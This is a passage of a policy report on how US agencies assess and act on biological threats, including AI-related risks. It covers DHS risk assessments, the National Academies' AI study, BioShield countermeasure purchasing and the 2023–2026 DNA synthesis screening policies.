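|---|---|---|---|
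| 12 plans for responding to an attack | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 capabilities for detection or response | 1 | 5 | 1 |

GAO could not verify the indirect use in any of the seven plans, or the partial use in three of the five capabilities, because officials had no documents to show it. For two of the three plans that did not use the assessments, officials told GAO they had not known the assessments existed. Only one capability, the detection program BioWatch, had a direct link to the assessments. DHS had used them to confirm that BioWatch could generally detect the highest-risk agents.

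The low numbers do not prove that the assessments were wrong or useless, because GAO chose the seven capabilities as examples, not as a representative sample of DHS's work, and it found the response plans generally consistent with the assessments. But DHS had no written procedure for when planners should consult the assessments. GAO recommended one, and DHS agreed. Four years later, DHS postponed it indefinitely while it worked on new tools to estimate how much risk each of 102 programs could remove. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

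The committee and the department had argued for years over how to model a terrorist. Better mathematics alone would not have fixed the problem, because some of the people writing the department's response plans had never heard of the resulting risk assessment.

### The first federal assessment of AI

In Executive Order 14110, the White House called for two assessments. It gave DHS 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons, focusing on biological ones, and to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing AI models. It gave the Defense Department 120 days to commission a National Academies study of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. The study also had to consider the security implications of training AI on biological data that the government owns or pays for.

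The order required DHS to consult the Energy Department and the White House science office and, where appropriate, experts from AI companies, universities and independent testing groups. MeriTalk lists largely the same groups as contributors to the finished report. The order did not require DHS to consult HHS or the intelligence agencies, although they hold much of the government's knowledge about pathogens and possible attackers.

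The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office completed the 24-page report in late April 2024, and DHS published it on 21 June. In Nover's interview *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said it had focused on chemical and biological threats because AI was further along in those fields and the Energy Department was preparing a separate classified report on radiological and nuclear threats.

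The office concluded that AI could lower the barriers for people who want to plan and carry out an attack. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes its warning that weak regulation and enforcement, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research more likely, whether deliberate or accidental. Access to a laboratory remained a hurdle, but cloud laboratories, which run experiments remotely for customers, might let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. The office also reported that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates and generated false information, according to Axios' *DHS*.

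Such findings show whether AI raises or lowers the risk, but not by how much. An analyst would have to decide which step of an event tree "lower barriers" applies to, and how much it raises the chance of success, before entering it.

FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that the office proposed keeping some sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that AI could train on. The office also wanted a standard set of test questions for chatbots, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers. It recommended adding AI risks to the plan for carrying out the national biodefense strategy, and creating "safe harbor" rules to protect people who report problems. Defense One adds that the office wanted more oversight of access to remote-controlled laboratories.

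The report's recommendations were not binding. The White House had asked for recommendations on regulation, but Callahan told Nover that her office was not requesting new powers or rules "in the first instance". She said it might reconsider if it found gaps. DHS told Defense One that the office would explore how to carry out the recommendations through existing coordination groups and related White House efforts. The order that called for the report remained in force for only seven more months.

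### The National Academies' report

The Defense Department's study continued through the change of administration and appeared in March 2025 as the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Its scope was narrower than the DHS report's. The National Academies had asked the committee to examine biological design tools and the data used to train them, and specifically threats that could spread from person to person and cause an epidemic or pandemic. Advice from general chatbots was therefore largely outside the study's scope.

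The committee examined three possible misuses. It found that existing tools could already design or redesign toxins, but the harm would probably stay local. Some tools might predict particular features linked to disease severity, which could help someone modify an existing pathogen, but poor data and the complexity of biology limited these tools. No available tool could design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could be used to train one. It also judged that AI design tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical agent.

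In event-tree terms, the committee assessed how much AI helps at the design step and found that it so far helps little with the later steps. It did not estimate how often anyone would attempt an attack. It presented its work as a technical assessment to use with a 2018 framework, which also considers what resources an attacker would need and how well defenses could limit the damage. The National Academies acknowledge a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of AI biological tools.

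Because the tools were changing quickly, the committee proposed an "if-then" strategy. AI models can learn only what is in their data, so new datasets give early warning of new abilities. For example, if scientists gather data that clearly link viral sequences to disease severity, the government should test whether AI models can now predict or design that severity. Once a capability passes an agreed threshold, officials should assess the risk and act to reduce it. The committee wanted the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to develop the strategy.

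With this approach, officials can watch for a new dataset or capability without estimating how many people want to misuse it, which is the weakest number in the event tree. However, most of the committee's examples lead only to more monitoring or another assessment, so they don't provide the triggers for action that Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, has called for.

In one of its examples, the committee advised the government to assess the risk of weapons development if AI models could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. Scientists have since used AI to design such viruses, so that condition may already be met, though these viruses infect only bacteria and one experiment may not show that models can do this predictably. Someone has to decide whether the condition has been met, but the National Academies are private institutions that can only advise, as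 Fuller (2025) notes in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, a news release on the study.

### What a joint report can lose

Classification can keep officials from seeing the full risk. In the invented example, suppose the first agency publishes its finding and the second classifies its own. Officials without a security clearance would see a twofold rise, and only those who read both reports could work out that the rise was fourfold. The second agency may have good reason to classify its finding, but the officials who write rules for DNA suppliers or plan a hospital response may be unable to read it.

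DHS classified its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment as secret, then later declassified portions so that the National Research Council could publish its review. The committee's draft said it had become more critical partly because it received the assessment only after finishing its interim review. DHS countered that it had sent copies to two committee members, including Parnell, months before the interim review came out. In 2024, a DHS office recommended common guidance on how agencies should classify information about AI and CBRN threats, which suggests that agencies did not yet have such guidance.

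Agreeing on the wording can hide even more. If one department believes that AI has no effect on a step and another believes that it quadruples the chance of success, both can sign a sentence saying that AI "may increase" the risk. That sentence is true, but it omits the disagreement, which is what an official most needs to know about. FedScoop reported that DHS released its 2024 report only after apparent suggestions from presidential advisers. Readers of the final text cannot check whether anyone softened the findings.

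Merging analysts' estimates into one number also hides disagreement. Suppose four of five analysts think people attempt the attack in the example once a century, while the fifth thinks they attempt it once a year. With both AI doublings, the middle estimate gives an expected harm of 4 deaths a year, but the average of the five gives 83. A reader who sees only these figures can't tell that one analyst disagrees with the rest by a factor of a hundred. That analyst may be careless, or may have seen intelligence that the others have not.

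DHS accused the National Research Council of leaving a dissenting view out of its draft report. At a meeting in February 2007, Parnell and another committee member argued that fixed probabilities could not represent an intelligent adversary. According to DHS, a third member, Stephen Pollock, replied that an intelligence analyst could have taken the attacker's reasoning into account when choosing a probability. This account comes from one side of the dispute, and Pollock may have changed his mind before the committee reached its unanimous conclusion. Still, the committee and DHS disagreed most on this point, and officials would have learned from a short note in the report that the experts had debated it.

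A joint assessment can remedy this with little effort by giving each agency's estimate for each step, with its range, and stating which agencies disagree and why. Such an assessment would be harder to summarize for a busy official, but a reader could redo the calculation when an estimate changes.

### The biennial threat assessment and S. 4363

The U.S. Code's *Update of national biodefense implementation plan* (2024) already requires the secretaries of HHS, Defense, Agriculture and Homeland Security to jointly assess biological threats to the United States, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. They must consult the Director of National Intelligence. They had to report their first findings to Congress within a year of 1 January 2021 and must update them "biennially, as appropriate", which leaves some room to skip an update. The assessment must be unclassified, but the departments can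 add a classified annex.

The law does not mention AI or name the Energy Department or the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests models. The four secretaries need to consult other agencies only "as appropriate". The law also calls for an assessment of threats, which is narrower than an assessment of risk. As Parnell and colleagues explain, a threat depends on an adversary's intentions and capabilities, while risk also includes the likely consequences, given the country's vulnerabilities.

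The departments must review the assessment and then update the plan for carrying out the national biodefense strategy, including who does what and with which resources. But this section of the law does not change any agency's existing authority. If the assessment showed that nobody had the authority to regulate a dangerous use of AI, the departments could record that in the updated plan, but the plan could not grant the authority.

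A bill in Congress, S. 4363, would require the departments to propose how to close such gaps. Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced it in April 2026. *Kaine & Budd Introduce Bill to Boost Safety and Security*, from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine, points out that the government last issued the biodefense strategy in 2022 and has since reorganized important biosecurity bodies. The bill would also revive annual briefings to Congress on the strategy. The U.S. Code required these briefings only until March 2025.

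The *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would add an analysis of "engineering biology risks" to the next biennial update. The departments would have to describe the threat, review current research on defenses, and identify gaps and overlaps in their powers and regulations. They would also have to recommend improvements, including programs to set and enforce safeguards, and supply detailed legislative proposals. The bill would require them to consult outside experts, including life scientists who had received no federal grant or contract in the past five years and so would have less reason to worry about offending the agencies that fund research.

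The bill does not mention AI either. Its definition of the risk includes the misuse of "methods, tools, or information" related to engineering biology, which seems to cover a biological design tool but less clearly covers a general chatbot that helps someone with laboratory work. The requirement would apply only once, although AI models change within months. The bill also does not require the departments to report their disagreements. The departments would be judging gaps in their own powers, and they might prefer to ask for more authority themselves rather than see it go to another body.

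The Congressional Research Service still listed S. 4363 as an option for Congress in November 2026. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Unlike current law, the bill would require the assessment to include an estimate of the funding needed for the recommended programs, so Congress would receive a description of the threat and the estimated cost of addressing it in the same document.

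## From a threat finding to a purchase

After the attacks of 2001, the US government wanted vaccines and drugs against biological weapons, but companies had little reason to develop them. The diseases were rare, so the government would be the main customer, and a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing whether the government would buy the product. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, HHS can promise to buy a product years before it is ready, but only if the product protects against an agent that DHS has formally found to be a threat to national security. The DHS finding therefore has a legal consequence, which the department's 2024 report on AI did not have.

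### How the chain works

Current U.S. law (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*) requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess current and emerging chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "on an ongoing basis", in consultation with HHS and other agencies. The Secretary must use all relevant information the department is entitled to see, however highly classified.

The Secretary then decides which agents threaten the population enough to affect national security, a decision called a material threat determination. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *The Project BioShield Act* notes that this determination is separate from periodic studies such as the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. Because a determination is a yes or a no, the Secretary can make one without estimating how many attacks to expect each year, but two agents on the resulting list may pose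 very different risks.

Next, the HHS Secretary assesses what exposure to each listed agent would do to public health and decides which agents require countermeasures. The two secretaries must promptly tell Congress about new determinations and send it every current material threat determination by 15 March each year.

HHS then has to work out what to buy and how much, with advice from the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, an interagency group created in 2006. The head of ASPR leads the group, which includes the government's main health agencies and the Defense, Homeland Security, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs departments. Under a 2013 law, ASPR must produce an annual strategy and a five-year budget plan that runs from basic research to replacing expired stock. The HHS Secretary makes the final decision and must consider how many doses the stockpile needs, whether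 a company could deliver them within ten years, and whether the product lacks a large commercial market.

Finally, HHS pays for the product from the special reserve fund, which Congress sets aside for this purpose. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of ASPR, manages the contracts. Until 2016, the President had to approve each purchase. Now the President has to approve only when the two secretaries want to invite companies to develop a missing product and commit the government in advance to buying it.

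HHS pays mostly on delivery. On a $400 million contract, it could pay up to $40 million in advance, which the company would have to return if it failed to perform. HHS could also pay $20 million for each development milestone, up to $200 million in all, and the company would keep that money even if the product later failed.

| Step | Legal basis in title 42 | Who decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
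| Threat assessment | § 247d-6b(c)(2)(A)(i) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Assessment of current and emerging threats |
| Material threat determination | § 247d-6b(c)(2)(A)(ii) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Determination and notice to Congress |
| Need for countermeasures | § 247d-6b(c)(2)(B) | HHS Secretary | Second determination and notice to Congress |
| Requirement | §§ 247d-6b(c)(5), 300hh-10 and 300hh-10a | HHS Secretary, with the enterprise's advice | Quantities, strategy and five-year budget plan |
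| Purchase | § 247d-6b(c)(6), (c)(7) and (g) | HHS Secretary, through BARDA | Notice to Congress and a contract |

Since 2013, HHS has also been able to rely on a determination outside purchasing, when it authorizes the emergency use of an unapproved product.

### Anthrax, 2004 to 2014

The first contract was for a new type of anthrax vaccine. On 4 November 2004, less than four months after President Bush signed the act, HHS announced that it would pay the company VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses, to be delivered within three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007) puts all the program's early awards at about $2.3 billion, so this contract accounted for more than a third of the money.

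HHS ended VaxGen's contract in December 2006 after the company missed a milestone. VaxGen had delivered no vaccine, so it kept only about $2 million, which it had spent on security upgrades HHS required. Payment on delivery had protected public money but left the company to finance most of the development. A law enacted on 19 December, the date of the termination letter, created BARDA and allowed milestone payments.

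HHS spent $1.454 billion from the fund on other anthrax products.

| Anthrax product | Doses | Cost | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaxGen's new vaccine | None | $2 million | 2004 |
| Existing vaccine | 28.75 million | $700 million | 2005–2012 |
| Raxibacumab, a treatment | 125,000 | $530 million | 2006–2013 |
| Anthrax immune globulin, a treatment | 20,000, half of them as unfinished material | $224 million | 2006–2013 |

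The process gave the country an anthrax vaccine and two treatments to stockpile, but not the new vaccine that HHS had first ordered. It was also slow. HHS made its first raxibacumab award in June 2006, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve the drug until December 2012. HHS had already added it to the stockpile, because the law lets the government buy unapproved products if the data suggest that they will qualify for approval.

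### Determinations without a product

By 2014, HHS had devoted about 90 percent of BioShield's purchasing money to anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin. It had bought nothing through the program against the other eight biological agents on the department's list, which included plague and Ebola.

The government can have good reasons not to buy a countermeasure for a listed threat. The Congressional Research Service points out that an ordinary commercial drug might already work against the agent, or that a new one might take too much time and money to develop. BARDA was also supporting an antibiotic that could treat both plague and tularemia, another disease on the list, and might sell commercially as a treatment for common infections.

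However, the law sets no deadline for HHS to decide on a product or obtain one. The March deadlines apply to reports, so the departments could postpone a decision for years and still send every report on time. The law also sets no date for reviewing old determinations. A 2014 House bill would have made DHS check whether the agents on its list still posed a material threat. If DHS had dropped any, some products would have become ineligible for the fund.

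### When requirements exceed the money

Congress initially funded BioShield ten years in advance, appropriating $5.593 billion for 2004 to 2013, which made it easier for companies to justify investing in a product. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, HHS could not spend the money on products for natural diseases or other health threats unless they also qualified as countermeasures under the program.

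Congress could still reverse its decision, and over the decade it removed $2.291 billion, or 41 percent. About $1.8 billion of this went to BARDA, mostly to develop countermeasures, so it still served much the same purpose. But Congress also moved $137 million to pandemic flu and $304 million to basic research.

HHS committed the remaining $3.3 billion at an average of $330 million a year, compared with the $560 million a year Congress had planned. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could use this record to justify a smaller budget. That would be a little unfair, since HHS could not spend money that Congress had moved elsewhere.

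In fiscal year 2014, Congress switched to annual funding and provided $255 million, less than half the annual average it had authorized. An authorization sets how much Congress may provide, but does not itself provide the money. The current law authorizes $7.1 billion for 2019 to 2028, or about $710 million a year, up to half of which can go to development. If HHS finds that it has less than $1.5 billion available for purchases, it must tell Congress what effect this will have, but Congress does not have to respond.

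The enterprise's five-year budget plan shows Congress how far needs exceed funding. ASPR projected a shortfall of $33.5 billion, or $6.7 billion a year. That is more than nine times BioShield's average annual authorization, although the shortfall also covers other programs. Each purchase also adds to future needs, because products expire. The FDA can extend the shelf life of stored drugs, but its extension program excludes vaccines and antitoxins, which are among the most expensive items in the stockpile.

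### Criticism of the enterprise

A year and a half into the COVID-19 pandemic, the National Academies' *Ensuring an Effective Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise* (2021), an evaluation requested by ASPR, reported "substantial confusion" about the enterprise's mission, scope and responsibilities. The government had restructured the enterprise twice. It added unknown and natural threats after the 2009 flu pandemic, then narrowed the enterprise's scope and classified its deliberations between 2017 and 2019. When COVID-19 arrived, the government launched Operation Warp Speed as an additional coordinating group, although coordination was supposed to be the enterprise's role.

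Classification can hide weaknesses from an attacker, but it also makes it harder for companies to learn what the government wants to buy. The committee recommended telling companies and the public about priorities in advance. It also wanted an advisory committee of companies, local officials and others outside the federal government. Some of its members might profit from the advice they give, so HHS would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

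The National Academies also called for measurable goals, regular tests of readiness, and members senior enough to get recommendations carried out. They asked the administration and Congress to give the enterprise the authority and resources to do its job. HHS has since relaunched the enterprise, but it still only advises under the BioShield law. The HHS Secretary decides what to buy within the budget Congress sets.

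### Agents that nobody has listed

If a chatbot makes it easier to produce a pathogen that is already on the list, the existing process can handle it. DHS would not need a new determination, and HHS could decide that a higher chance of attack justifies more doses. HHS must already review the stockpile against current threats every year, but the law does not require it to consider tests of AI models.

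A new or heavily modified agent would be harder to deal with. In 2004, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), Congress asked the head of GAO to assess the threat from technology that could produce drug-resistant, mutated or bioengineered agents over the next ten years. DHS's list has some flexibility, since it includes both ordinary and multi-drug-resistant anthrax, and broad groups such as volatile nerve agents. DHS could perhaps list a group of engineered viruses in the same way, although the law does not say how broad a group can be.

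HHS would face a larger problem when buying an unapproved product, because it needs evidence that the product will probably qualify for approval within ten years. Nobody can test a vaccine directly against a virus that does not yet exist. Tests that look for a known genetic sequence could also fail. The Atlantic Council describes an experiment in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins while preserving their function, and most commercial DNA screening programs missed them.

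Cost also limits this approach. Apart from the canceled VaxGen vaccine, HHS had bought or ordered 11 products by 2014, at an average of about $300 million each. It could not afford a separate product for every variant that a design tool might suggest.

### Buying capabilities

A requirement can instead name something the country should be able to do, such as produce a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus within a set time. Officials would then invest in platforms, which are methods that use much of the same equipment to make many different vaccines or drugs. They could also buy detection systems and protective equipment that work against many agents.

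HHS has tried this before. Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered a review of the whole countermeasures system, and HHS published the review in August 2010. Around that time, the enterprise adopted a capability-based approach, but it narrowed its scope again in 2017.

The case for capabilities rests partly on how outbreaks grow. If ten people are infected and the number doubles every week, 2,560 people are infected after eight weeks and 40,960 after twelve. A platform that delivers a vaccine in week eight instead of week twelve would therefore deliver it when the outbreak is one-sixteenth the size, whichever virus is causing it. Earlier detection could gain the same four weeks. Masks and cleaner indoor air could slow the spread even before anyone knows what the virus is.

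The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) calls better indoor air one of the most promising public health measures and asks Congress to require a research plan for it. The commission, now part of the Atlantic Council, has since recommended investing in AI to spot outbreaks, diagnose disease and design countermeasures. Most of these investments would also help against natural outbreaks, so they would be useful even if no attack ever happened.

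But capabilities cannot replace every stockpile. A person exposed to anthrax or botulinum toxin may need treatment within days, before even a very fast platform could produce a new drug. AI might shorten the design stage, but someone would still have to test the drug for safety and manufacture it.

HHS can use the BioShield fund to buy only drugs, biological products and medical devices that protect against agents that DHS has listed, so air filters for schools would almost certainly not qualify. But HHS can add protective equipment to the stockpile without a material threat determination, and since December 2022 the law has expressly allowed it to pay companies to keep manufacturing capacity in reserve. BARDA can also develop products against emerging diseases that DHS has not listed.

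It is also hard to know when the government has bought enough. HHS can count doses and refuse to pay for missing ones, but it cannot count readiness this way. A factory that has stood idle for years is an easy target for budget cuts, and its skilled staff may leave if the money stops. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense describes a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which Congress provides emergency money in each crisis because it invested too little beforehand.

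HHS could test a contractor's capability by sending it the sequence of a harmless virus without warning and making part of the payment depend on how quickly it produces a set number of trial doses. This would show whether the factory could work quickly, but not whether the resulting vaccine would protect anyone against a dangerous virus.

### What other programs could copy

HHS cannot use the BioShield fund to buy a product unless DHS has listed the agent, but it does not have to buy anything once DHS has done so. Even this limited link gives companies and officials a reason to pay attention to the finding. BARDA must check the list before signing a BioShield contract, whereas a planner could ignore the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment.

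The law also names the official responsible for each decision and requires that Congress be notified. The Secretary of Homeland Security can rely on classified intelligence, but the resulting list of agents is public. Officials in other agencies can therefore act on the finding without the security clearance needed to see the evidence behind it.

Congress could apply these features to AI by having the Commerce Secretary decide, from CAISI's tests, whether a model significantly helps people produce a listed agent. HHS would then have 90 days to say whether the stockpile needs to change, a kind of deadline that BioShield lacks. Congress could add this to a preparedness bill such as the one announced in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

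CAISI would still need developers' consent to test their models. The finding would lead only to HHS purchases from companies that want to sell. To make a DNA supplier check its orders, the government would need a different legal power.

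## From a threat finding to a rule: synthesis screening, 2023 to 2026

Biologists usually buy long pieces of DNA by entering the sequence on a supplier's website, and the DNA arrives by post. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the people who place them, for signs of danger. An AI-designed virus is harmless while it exists only as a computer file. To make the virus, an attacker without the equipment to make DNA would have to get an order past a supplier.

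Synthesis companies began screening orders without any law requiring it. Scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and within a few years private groups had written screening software for suppliers, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, later agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers.

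The software compares each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, an employee has to work out what the sequence is, who wants it and whether they are allowed to have it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that the price of genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. If screening cost $10 an order, to use an invented figure, it would equal 1 percent of the price of a $1,000 gene but 10 percent of the price of a $100 gene. A competitor who skips the checks can charge less. Gronvall proposed requiring all federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, so that screening would win customers. The White House adopted this idea in 2023.

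### From the first order to the November policy

| Date | Step | In charge | Lever | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders a screening framework | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Planned conditions on research funding | OSTP finished in six months |
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP publishes the framework | OSTP, with NIST supporting | Conditions on research funding | Conditions began on 26 April 2025 |
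| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement | OSTP, with the national security adviser | Tougher funding conditions | Due in 90 days |
| 3 August 2025 | The deadline passes | OSTP | The 2024 framework, with its status unclear | 15 months late in the end |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | White House, with NIST setting standards and testing | Funding conditions, certified suppliers and fraud law | Full effect in October 2027 |

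In 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed OSTP to "encourage" suppliers to adopt comprehensive, verifiable screening, according to *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, by the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. OSTP cannot regulate suppliers, so the White House relied on the agencies that fund research. These agencies would make screening a condition of their funding, Science|Business reported in *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create biothreats*. OSTP could build on the baseline technical standards for the industry in the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which HHS had published earlier in the same month as the order.

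When OSTP announced the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), it only recommended that suppliers screen, but from 26 April 2025 federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. According to *Customers* (2025), a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a researcher could meet this requirement by finding the declaration on the supplier's website.

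Nine days after the condition took effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. The order gave an instruction to "revise or replace" the framework so that it takes a "commonsense approach", according to Rutgers's guidance for its researchers. It also called for penalties and for steps to cover buyers without federal funding, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained at the time.

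The White House then missed its own deadline, and suppliers could not be sure what applied in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration "nixed" the 2024 framework, but the Johns Hopkins center found no explicit repeal in the order. The health department also kept ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* online, with a note that a replacement would follow.

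Meanwhile, the old framework had a stricter stage due to begin on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that it had not issued any eleven days before the deadline. The White House replaced the framework about three weeks after the deadline.

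ChinaTalk attributes the delay to waning attention, saying biosecurity "largely fell off their radar" until a series of AI incidents in 2026 revived interest. This is a commentator's view, but it fits press reports of thin biosecurity staffing at the White House. OSTP was also writing a separate policy on high-risk research under the same order, which it published only in July 2026. Outside groups had sent detailed suggestions before the deadline, including *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, so a lack of outside advice probably did not cause the delay.

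### A flaw that suppliers fixed first

In October 2025, two months after the missed deadline, *Science* published a study led by Microsoft researchers, who found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned proteins (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*).

A gene specifies which amino acids a cell joins into a chain, and the chain folds into a protein. Quite different chains can fold into nearly the same shape and do the same job. A biological design tool can therefore change much of a toxin's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function. Software that looks for a close match to the original sequence may miss the altered version.

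Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program flags any protein at least 80 percent identical to a listed toxin. It would miss a version in which the tool had changed 40 percent of the amino acids. The supplier could lower the threshold to 50 percent, but the program would then also flag more harmless proteins, and an employee would have to check each one.

The researchers tested their designs only on computers and did not show that any of them would be dangerous. But the gap in the software was real. Although no federal rule required it, the companies that make the software wrote and distributed fixes before the paper's publication could alert potential attackers to the problem.

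This route was much shorter than going through a joint risk assessment and a government requirement. The people who found the flaw could reach the people able to fix it, and the fix was a software update. The same route would not work as well for a finding that calls for expensive changes or that companies have a commercial reason to ignore. A fix also protects nobody if a supplier does not install it or does not screen at all. The Hindustan Times article argues that someone has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them. Thirteen months after the study, the White House gave NIST part of that job.

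### What the November 2026 policy requires

The duty to buy from certified suppliers, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers", also applies to those who receive federal life sciences money through another recipient. It covers DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The fullest public account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that wants Congress to go further.

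| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the supplier | The supplier vouches for itself | NIST verifies screening software and tests suppliers |
| What suppliers screen | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) in an order, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Sales of the machines | Sales, plus a machine that refuses any job a verified screener has not authorized |
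| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The records could help investigators trace an order that looked harmless when the supplier filled it. The rule for benchtop machines matters because a laboratory that owns one no longer needs to order each sequence. These machines can work offline only in limited cases, under conditions that NIST has verified.

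Much of the policy depends on work NIST has yet to do. NIST must write the standards for screening and for verifying screeners. It must also maintain the list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on the list. It will test screeners and suppliers by posing as an adversary, and it will standardize how and when they report suspicious orders. NIST already works with industry on screening standards, but it has only about eleven months before the policy takes full effect.

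NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Without that funding, NIST may not have verified enough screeners by October 2027. The White House would then have to postpone the rule, or researchers would struggle to find a supplier they could legally use.

The penalties come from the 2025 order. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, every federal contract or grant for life sciences research must state that compliance is material to payment. The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, covers a false statement only if it could affect the government's decision to pay. Because of the required wording, a university that certified its compliance while buying from an uncertified supplier would find it hard to argue that the breach was immaterial.

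A violator can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities will probably want to control DNA purchases centrally. Suppliers, however, mainly risk losing sales, because one that fails to qualify may still sell to any buyer that doesn't receive federal funding.

### Why the policy stops at federal money

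Congress has already given agencies the power to award research grants and some freedom to set the terms, and a university can reject those terms by refusing the money. The White House could therefore make screening a condition of those grants without a new statute, as long as the conditions stay within those powers.

A privately funded company has no such agreement with the government and asks for nothing that an agency could withhold. The President cannot create a general duty to screen by issuing a policy, so Congress would have to pass a law.

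Some private orders will be screened anyway. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to check everyone than to run two systems. But the policy does not require this, and suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Under the policy, agencies should carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability" to all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative found no enforcement mechanism for this. The 2025 order's call to extend screening beyond federal funding is therefore still largely unmet.

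Funding conditions are also easy to undo. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, and a later president could weaken or withdraw it without asking Congress. Suppliers have some reason to expect this, since the conditions in the 2024 framework had been in force for only nine days when Trump ordered a replacement.

### Research that stays on a computer

The White House used the same mechanism in its July 2026 policy on high-risk research. The policy restricts certain research abroad and dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means work that could make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with oversight based on the possible consequences of the work. The new approach can therefore also cover newly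 designed agents.

But the policy largely exempts purely computational research. The July policy does not forbid a federally funded team from training and publishing a model that designs new viruses. It applies if the team wants to build one of the designs and the virus would meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function. If a privately funded group downloads the model and orders the DNA, neither the July policy nor the November one binds it.

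One reason to treat computational work differently is that the same models can design medicines. Another is that a rule against risky designs would require officials to judge which files are dangerous before anyone has tested them in a laboratory. The exemption makes more sense if screening reliably stops dangerous designs from being made into DNA, but screening cannot yet do this because the policy does not cover private buyers.

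The White House's OSTP will convene agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, including computational research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The agencies could notice that a new model has changed the risk, but monitoring alone would not stop anyone from releasing the model.

### Bills to cover everyone

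In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in signing a letter that asked Congress to make screening and records of orders mandatory (GEN, *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*). AI companies have an interest in this solution because it places most of the burden on DNA suppliers. That does not make the proposal wrong, and some of those suppliers also signed the letter.

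Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026, joined by Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers. The bill would also have NIST set up a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and it would require the executive branch to review the government's existing biosecurity powers, plan how to close the gaps, and begin carrying out that plan within current law.

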